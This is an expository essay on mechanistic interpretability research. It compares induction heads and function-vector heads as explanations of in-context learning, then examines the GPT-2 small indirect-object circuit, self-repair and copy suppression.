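In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in a prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that one simple kind of attention head, the induction head, might be responsible for most of this ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that removing induction heads from larger models did little harm to in-context learning, as long as another kind of head stayed in place. The two studies measured in-context learning differently, so they disagree less than they seem to.

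### How an induction head copies

An induction head follows the rule [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. If token B came immediately after token A earlier in the text, the head makes B a more likely prediction when A appears again. For example, suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later repeats "Mrs". The model splits "Dursley" into several tokens, beginning with "D", so A is "Mrs" and B is "D".

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At the first "D", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and records there that "Mrs" came before "D". At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to the "D" and raises the logit of "D". The same steps then lead from "D" to the next piece of the name, so the circuit can repeat a whole passage.

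An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also push the model toward the wrong token. Olsson and colleagues found that once induction heads had formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

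### Choosing a measure in 2022

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that researchers already used the term "in-context learning" in two ways. Some meant few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes the next one. Others meant that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because more context precedes the later tokens.

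They chose the second meaning because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviors, but said it correlates with few-shot performance on average.

They measured it using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 10 percent at position 50 and 15 percent at position 500. Its losses are about 2.3 and 1.9, so its score is 1.9 − 2.3 = −0.4. They admitted that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

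"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by what it does on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice, because the circuit could not yet be traced through the weights of large models. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). This definition covers more than one mechanism. The paper reports signs of a second version of the circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it. The paper calls both versions induction heads.

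### The case for a larger role

A head that only repeats text word for word could not account for much few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that some heads also do a "fuzzy" version of the task, [A\*][B\*] ... [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. For example, a head might match an English word to its French equivalent earlier in the text and then promote a translation of the word that followed the French one.

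"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave six arguments that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, drawing on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. One argument was based on timing. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the advantage at token 500 jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor the heads.

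More evidence came from changing the architecture so that a head could see the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it sooner. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced the score, and in models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from these heads. The researchers could also work out from the weights of such models why the heads should have this effect.

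For large models, they relied on examples and extrapolation. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that met the narrow definition and also did something more abstract. One translated between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines with the same pairing of categories. Finally, they argued that the mechanism was probably the same in small and large models because the two looked alike on nearly every measurement.

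Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. They also suggested that models might learn to combine heads across layers during the jump, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

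The in-context learning score may not measure few-shot learning. After the score jumped during training, it was almost the same for a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although the 2020 paper on GPT-3 had reported that larger models are better few-shot learners. A large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so its loss is lower by about the same amount at token 50 and token 500. For example, a small model with losses of 3.4 and 3.0 at those tokens would get the same score as a large one with losses of 2.4 and 2.0.

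### Function-vector heads

Meanwhile, Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, had proposed a different explanation of few-shot learning. They found that a model condenses the task in its examples into a vector. If the examples pair words with their opposites, researchers can extract this vector and add it to the model's computation on another prompt. The model will then give opposites there, even if that prompt contains no useful examples. The attention heads that carry this information are called function-vector heads.

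Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. To compute a head's induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. At each token in the second half, they measured how much attention the head paid to the token that had followed it in the first half. They averaged this over 1,000 sequences.

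Yin and Steinhardt measured a head's function-vector score by intervening on the model. They recorded the head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot: cold, up: down" might become "hot: down, up: cold", and the prompt no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from the correct prompts and measured how far this moved the model back toward the right answer.

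The top 2 percent of heads on each score were mostly different heads. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the others had between 5 and 15 percent. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

### Ablation with exclusion

This correlation makes the results of any ablation harder to interpret. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and researchers remove the 50 with the highest induction scores. Few-shot accuracy falls by 20 points, compared with 3 points when they remove 50 random heads. If 5 of the 50 are also strong function-vector heads, those 5 might cause most of the drop. The researchers can check by keeping those 5 and instead removing the next 5 heads on the induction ranking. If accuracy now falls by only 4 points, the other induction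 heads were contributing little.

Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads whenever they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. When no heads were spared, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. When function-vector heads were spared, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

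They then repeated the ablations with the 2022 measure, which they renamed the token-loss difference. They subtracted the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50, so a higher number is better and the −0.4 in the earlier example becomes 0.4. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this number more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

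The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads on few-shot tasks, because researchers find these heads by their effect on few-shot answers but find induction heads only by where they attend. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage without removing it. The induction score also covers only half of the 2022 definition, since a head can attend to the right token and fail to copy it. The difference in selection methods affects the main finding about induction heads less, because that finding comes from comparing them with random heads.

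Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the Pythia models during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behavior, while no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. Function-vector heads might instead combine induction with something else, but that would make it hard to explain why removing the ones with low induction scores does so much damage.

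### Do the two measures come apart elsewhere?

The closest replication is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale: an ordinary one, one deepened during training by copying layers, and one that runs a block of layers twice. They used ablation with exclusion on all three. In each model, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse held for the token-loss difference. But when they removed larger numbers of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the deepened and looped models than in the ordinary one, so how much these heads matter depends partly on how a model acquires its depth.

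Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain why the measures give different results. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levels off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing. In a hypothetical example, removing function-vector heads adds 0.5 to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500. Removing the function-vector heads does more damage at both positions but leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while removing the induction heads lowers it by 0.2.

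Some later results seem to support the older view. When Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, removed the top 3 percent of induction heads, accuracy fell sharply on seven classification datasets, mainly because the models stopped answering with one of the labels in the prompt, such as "positive" or "negative". Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. Neither study excluded function-vector heads from removal, so the drops may come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads.

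Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short repeated sequences into the training text. The heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list.

The most informative experiment weakens copying during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a 1-billion-parameter model without penalizing its mistakes on tokens it could have predicted by copying, which made up 31.7 percent of the text. By the end, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's. Skipping the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no such effect in the first 5,000 steps, so the weaker copying was not simply a result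 of less training.

They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than find it in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5 percent for the model with weakened copying and 20.6 percent for the ordinary one. Sometimes an example in the prompt has the same answer as the question, so the model can succeed by copying. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with weakened copying did better, at 22.1 percent against 15.1 percent. Even so, its token-loss difference got worse over training, while the ordinary model's rose suddenly.

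These accuracies are low, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, although two further pairs of runs and a larger pair showed similar trends. Copying also did not disappear completely. Still, function-vector heads developed in the model with weakened copying and remained important for few-shot tasks. If these heads depend on induction to develop, they seem to need much less of it than an ordinary model develops.

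### The return of fuzzy matching

Few-shot learning could still use something *like* induction. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. When they removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a passage, it paraphrased, changing, for example, "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Removing the word-copying heads damaged translation instead. The two groups had little overlap, which counts against the suggestion that the same heads usually do both literal and fuzzy copying. The translating head from 2022 had also scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

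Other heads apply the same idea to operations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2+3=6". The model followed this rule on 86 percent of new sums. With six heads ablated, it never followed the rule and did ordinary addition perfectly. These heads carry the instruction to add one from the examples to the new sum, and none of them is a function-vector head in Todd's sense.

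Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace such a process in more detail. Their prompts label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", so a model cannot have learned the answer in training. At each label, about twenty middle-layer heads store the class of the preceding sentence, much as a previous-token head stores the preceding token. Later heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the label whose class matches. Gao and Gao call these later heads, in effect, "induction heads keyed on a class".

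This is close to the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed, but the heads that do it don't have to pass the narrow test. In one of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that score highest on the usual induction test inhibit the process. Removing them increased the model's preference for the right label by about a nat, which multiplies that label's odds by roughly 2.7.

The meaning of "induction head" has also shifted. In 2022 it meant a head that copies random sequences, but by 2026 it could also mean a head that matches one kind of thing and copies another. The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning is probably false of larger models in the narrow sense, but may be partly true in the wider one. If the term came to cover any head that finds a relevant example and copies something from it, the claim would be very hard to refute.

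### How the four views read the split

To a mechanist, "in-context learning" looks like a lumping error, because removing different sets of heads mainly affects different measures of it. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, since Plaut's networks could show it without having separate modules. But the mechanists' argument from prediction and control also requires the split to hold under other interventions, and it held when Şahin and colleagues changed the training rather than removing heads.

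The same reasoning does not justify defining a new ability for every kind of head. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the outputs of word-copying heads between translation prompts, the model translated a different word. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of its answer. Translation needs both a word and a target language, so this result is no reason to split it into two abilities.

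Colaço would want evidence from the behavior of intact models. Some was available in 2022. The token-loss difference barely changed with model size, although few-shot performance did. During training, the token-loss difference also stays roughly constant after its early jump, while few-shot accuracy keeps improving. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained is stronger evidence because, with no components removed, it can do few-shot tasks even as its token-loss difference gets worse. On this view, the 2025 ablations gave researchers a reason to check whether in-context learning was one phenomenon, but these behavioral differences are what justify separating the two measures.

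Researchers later split few-shot learning further, following the order that Colaço recommends. In 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues distinguished recognizing which labels are possible from learning which label goes with which text by changing the labels in prompts. Two years later, Yang and colleagues looked for the corresponding heads. Removing the heads for recognizing labels cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Removing the heads for matching labels to texts lowered that share by only about 10 points but cut accuracy by about 30 points.

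Philosophers who stress purposes and instruments would call neither meaning of in-context learning the correct one. Researchers can compute the token-loss difference on any text at any stage of training, so it suited a study of when an ability appears. Few-shot accuracy is more useful to a developer who wants a model to follow examples in a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt preferred it partly because it was the standard meaning in the literature. Researchers can choose either measure, but they need evidence that a result about one also holds for the other.

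Anthropic researchers had described induction heads in 2021, before Olsson and colleagues adopted falling loss as their measure of in-context learning. Predicting repeated text improves a model's score on this measure, and induction heads repeat text. Şahin and colleagues later found that copying could predict almost a third of the tokens in their training data. Nothing suggests that Olsson and colleagues chose the measure because it favored induction heads, and they gave good reasons for choosing it. But the broad name "in-context learning" made it easy for readers to mistake a result about falling loss for one about learning from examples.

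### Applying the four tests

Olsson and colleagues were open about their choice of meaning in March 2022. They described both meanings of in-context learning, said which they were using and named its main drawback. Yin and Steinhardt were equally open in 2025 when they made few-shot accuracy their main measure. They reported results on both measures and gave the older one its own name so that readers would stop confusing the two.

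The two changes differ more clearly when judged by further evidence and new predictions. In 2022, the evidence that falling loss could stand in for few-shot learning was a general correlation and a few striking attention heads. If falling loss were a good substitute, removing induction heads should have sharply lowered few-shot accuracy in larger models. It did not when researchers left function-vector heads intact. The 2025 split, by contrast, implies that a model could lose much of its ability to copy and still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues confirmed this with a newly trained model and tasks that did not depend on copying.

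Şahin and colleagues also proposed changing the target again, by computing the token-loss difference only at positions where copying cannot give the right answer. On this measure, the model with weakened copying did about as well as the ordinary one. They explained the change openly, but this result only weakly supports it, because they had trained the weakened model on much the same positions. Their few-shot results are better evidence that the model could still use context. A stronger test of the new measure would be to see whether it predicts few-shot accuracy across models that other people have trained in the usual way.

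Olsson and colleagues said that they had not shown induction heads to be the main mechanism in large models, and Yin and Steinhardt listed the role of the remaining induction heads as an open question. Showing that function-vector heads matter for few-shot learning also does not explain how a model gets from examples to an answer. Gao and Gao have traced this process for binary sentence classification, but not for longer tasks or tasks with many classes.

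## Name mover heads and the indirect object task

Induction heads are also part of the best-known circuit in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. But the procedure they found in the network detects the name that appears twice and copies the other one. Identifying the recipient and copying the unrepeated name give the same answer on their prompts, so only other prompts can show which description fits the model.

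Many researchers have built on this account. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls the task the most replicated in research on circuit discovery. It checks search algorithms partly by whether they recover the heads Wang and colleagues found.

### How the circuit finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 sentence templates. The first part of each sentence mentions two people, and the second part repeats the name of the one who gives or says something. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

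The researchers used a technique called path patching to trace the circuit backward from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits of the two names, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. At each step they took one head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and passed it only to the later component they were studying. If the correct name's lead over the other name fell sharply, that connection mattered.

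The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and pass on similar information |
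| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little normally, but help to supply "Mary" if the name movers fail |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The S-inhibition heads effectively determine which name gets copied, because a name mover will copy almost any name it attends to. They pass the name movers the position of the first "John" and, less importantly, the name "John" itself as the one to avoid. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position information, the average lead fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favored the wrong name. When they reversed only the name information, the lead fell to 1.77.

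The induction heads have an unusual role here, mainly helping to indicate the position of the first "John" rather than predicting the next token.

Names for such roles can be misleading. Researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M's circuit for this task a previous-token head, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time across 150 ordinary texts. The label has better support for the two previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, which scored highest of all the model's heads for attending to the previous token in random sequences.

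### Why "Mary" rather than "John", but not why a name

To write "Mary", a model has to predict both that a name comes next, rather than "the" or "his", and which name it is. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" measures only the choice of name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, see this as an advantage, because it separates the circuit for choosing a name from whatever mechanism predicts that a name should follow. They still advise checking each logit separately, because the difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong name's logit.

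Ablating with averages doesn't test how the model knows that a name comes next, as Miller and colleagues pointed out. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, where a name could still come next. They also left all the MLP blocks working, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model chooses between two names, while the rest of the network provides the information it needs to make that choice.

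Comparing only the right and wrong names omits a large part of the behavior. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on almost every prompt, but gave it an average probability of only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter measure on 300 prompts of the same kind, counting an answer as right only if the model produced the name. The model succeeded on 79.7 percent of them. When the object was "the keys", it failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255.

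One possible reason is that "the keys to" is often followed by the thing the keys open, as in "the keys to the house". The model could then write "the" while still ranking "Mary" above "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a feature that represents cryptographic keys, but removing it did not help. Whatever the cause, "GPT-2 small names the indirect object" is a poor description of what the model writes after "the keys to", even if it accurately describes which name the model ranks higher.

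uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for ordinary prompts on which the circuit's whole output differed most from the model's. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. In the ten worst cases the model's top answer was always the right name, but in eight of them the circuit's top answer was "them". The replacement prompts probably explain this. In most of them a third person gives something to two others, as in "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", where "them" is a natural answer. It seems that components outside the circuit largely decide whether a name or a pronoun comes next.

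Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. The other four involved a basketball, so romance cannot explain them all. Their test was also harsh, because the replacement prompts could mention a different place and object. When the place and object matched, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, though the circuit still did very badly on some prompts.

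### Two descriptions that agree on the original prompts

Wang and colleagues summarize the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, remove any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. These steps don't refer to giving or receiving, so we can describe the behavior as "the model names the recipient" or as "the model names whoever has been mentioned only once".

The second description also covers sentences where the name that appears once is not the indirect object. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", Mary's name appears once, but she is the giver. If GPT-2 small answers "Mary" here using the same heads, the grammatical label is too narrow. The descriptions disagree more sharply when Mary is the recipient and her name is also repeated, because the algorithm then removes both names and has nothing left to output.

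Some later work has kept the task's name but dropped the grammar completely. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. The sequences contain no verbs or recipients. A one-layer model with two heads learned to predict the right name for all 60 possible sequences, which were also its training data. This is a reasonable way to study how attention can pick out the odd one out, but its only link to indirect objects is the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed, so it can't show whether GPT-2 small uses grammar.

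### Repeating Mary's name

Wang and colleagues tried such prompts, for example by adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. To check whether adding any sentence would cause these errors, they also tried prompts in which the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The model preferred "John" only 0.4 percent of the time on those prompts.

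Neither description predicts this result. If the model only removed repeated names, it would have no basis for choosing and should be wrong about half the time. If it used only who gives and who receives, Mary's good day should make no difference. The 23.4 percent error rate would result if the model reliably got about half the prompts right and chose at random on the rest, although it may not work that way.

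Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts. Some mentioned Mary twice and others three times. The table shows the average lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
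| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still favored "Mary" when her name appeared three times and John's only twice. This counts against another version of the algorithm, in which the model avoids whichever name appears most often.

On prompts that repeat both names, the original circuit did better than the full model, although its supposed algorithm should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers score a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it. The second "John" was the only repeated name in the original prompts, so the circuit includes connections from that word to the duplicate-token heads but not from a second "Mary". After the ablation, these heads can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which in effect marks "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention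 about equally between the two repeated names.

A score of 259 percent of the model's lead therefore suggests a problem with the circuit. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits used the same 26 heads but needed 10 more connections when Mary's name appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. They kept 77 and 78 percent of the model's lead, respectively. The heads had been identified well, but the three-step summary of what they do together was wrong for these prompts.

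The model still favors "Mary" when both names are repeated, apparently because two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". These heads might track who performs the action, or just attend to the most recent repeated name, which is always "John" in these prompts. A prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store. John, who had missed Mary, gave a drink to" would help separate these explanations, because Mary is still the recipient but her name is now the most recent repeated one. If the model switched to "John", that would suggest it relies on recency rather than grammar.

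For now, the evidence best supports adding a condition to the description of the behavior. Given two names, GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the one that isn't the giver's, but does so less reliably if that name is also repeated. In Craver and Darden's terms, repeating the recipient's name is an inhibiting condition, though it only partly inhibits the behavior.

### Backup heads and self-repair

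Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers and expected the model to fail, but the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They added eight of these heads to the circuit. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

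Whether the backup and negative heads belong in the circuit depends on how the circuit is judged. They matter little to how the intact model answers, and a smaller circuit without them was about as faithful as the full one. Wang and colleagues included them because they also wanted the circuit to be complete, meaning that it should keep matching the model when researchers remove the same heads from both. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of this test. When some sets of heads were removed, the correct name's lead over the other name differed between the circuit and the model by as much as 3.09, compared with a lead of 3.56 in the intact model.

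*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this compensation in models recalling facts, where ablating one attention layer led another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. They compared how much a head directly adds to the right token's logit with how far that logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3.

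They found self-repair in several families of models, especially in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Much of the repair did not come from anything like a backup head. Perhaps 30 percent came from a step that rescales the model's activations. Removing a head's output often makes the total activation smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left, including other components' support for the right answer.

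"Self-repair" is a broader term than "backup name mover", which described something eight heads do on one task. It covers how models respond to damage more generally, and this wider scope also helped researchers test an early explanation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

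### Negative heads and copy suppression

The negative name movers were harder to fit into an account of how the model succeeds, because they lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and concluded that it has a more general role.

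For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On the indirect object task, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary". Head 10.7 again attends to the earlier name and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's preference.

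McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head also opposed the continuation of repeated random sequences more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, which is further evidence that its role is not specific to names.

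Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair. After researchers ablate the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. If a head reduces Mary's lead by 2 before the ablation and by 0.5 afterward, it contributes 1.5 to the repair. The two negative heads account for 39 percent of self-repair on this task. The backup heads instead attend more to "Mary" when the name movers stop copying her name.

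The old label accurately described what head 10.7 does on the original prompts, but it would lead us to expect the head to suppress correct answers. On ordinary text, the head often suppresses wrong answers and improves the model's predictions overall. McDougall and colleagues concluded that a component can seem to follow an algorithm for one task when it is doing something more general.

### Circuits that change with the order of the names

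Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that mention Mary first and sentences that mention John first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Whenever a head attended strongly to a token, they looked for the signals from earlier components that were needed to keep that attention above a threshold. They then grouped the prompts by how many connections and signals their circuits shared.

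In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names. The 15 different wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered mainly by wording instead.

The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many signals, but the signals to head 9.9, one of the name movers, differ greatly between them. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, head 9.9 seems to rely on vaguer cues about the structure of the sentence. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading texts in which each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the signals passed their test for having a meaningful description.

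This makes the single circuit from 2022 look more like an average of two procedures than a procedure the model follows on every prompt. But Franco and colleagues included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their clusters do not show that the model behaves differently when the order of the names changes. Nainani and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When both names are repeated, GPT-2 small does better if the recipient comes first. They linked this to an early head that mostly attends to whichever name appears first. Nobody has shown that the signals found by Franco and colleagues cause the difference.

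### How the four views would describe the task

A mechanist could see copy suppression as a change like the one from traits to enzymes, because head 10.7's step also contributes to many other tasks. Copy suppression still helps explain the original task, since it accounts for why the lead is not larger and for some of the repair. The case for splitting the task by name order is weaker, because the two clusters share many parts and Franco and colleagues have not shown that either set of signals can handle its prompts from start to finish without the other.

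The prompts that repeat Mary's name fit Colaço's view well. The circuit gave researchers a reason to doubt the original description, but the intact model's outputs showed when the behavior becomes less reliable. If researchers had relied on the circuit alone, they would have adopted the description "names whoever has been mentioned only once", which the outputs contradict. Colaço could also accept copy suppression, because its description states a trigger and an effect. Self-repair needs more care because it describes a model that someone has damaged and may tell a user nothing about the intact one.

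The task suits the method well. The names are single tokens, there is an obvious wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues say they chose the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. The logit difference is a good measure for studying how heads pass information to each other, but a poor one for a developer who needs the model to produce the name. A linguist would want prompts that separate grammar from repetition.

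The skeptic's strongest complaint is about the label "indirect object identification." It suggests that a circuit with 87 percent faithfulness explains most of how GPT-2 small identifies recipients, but the circuit explains most of the model's preference between two names on prompts where repetition reveals the answer. Still, Wang and colleagues reported the probability of the right name alongside the logit difference, rather than switching to an easier measure after a failure, and they published the prompts on which their account did worst.

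### Which of the new descriptions hold up

Copy suppression does best on the four tests. McDougall and colleagues stated that they were redescribing heads known from narrower tasks, and they tested the new description on ordinary text and against the model's weights. The description also fits the heads' behavior on repeated random sequences. They acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

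The algorithm that removes repeated names predicts only some of the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues stated it explicitly and used it to correctly predict that repeating Mary's name would cause errors. But it does not predict that the model will still prefer "Mary" on three-quarters of those prompts, or how strong that preference will be. Nainani and colleagues supplied some of the missing connections but left open what determines which repeated name the model suppresses.

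Nobody has yet tested whether the division by name order predicts the model's behavior on new inputs. Franco and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their labels, and the effect of name order in the earlier study gives the division some independent support. To test it, researchers could use the signals to predict which name order will see the larger drop in performance after a particular change in wording, and then check the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

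## Whether different circuits show that a behavior should be split

Franco and colleagues found two clusters of circuits for the indirect object task, which raises the question of whether one name covers two behaviors when different prompts lead to different circuits. Mechanists would split the behavior if the circuits are distinct mechanisms. Colaço would also want a difference in what triggers the behavior, in the model's errors or in its other outputs. Even the mechanists' simpler rule is hard to apply, because a search can return one circuit for two mechanisms or two circuits for one.

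### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately made a search combine two mechanisms. They took addition problems such as "10 + 50 =" and entity-binding prompts about which object is in which box, and ran a search algorithm on each kind alone and on an equal mixture. Each circuit contained the top 5 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They then measured every circuit's faithfulness on both tasks:

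| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

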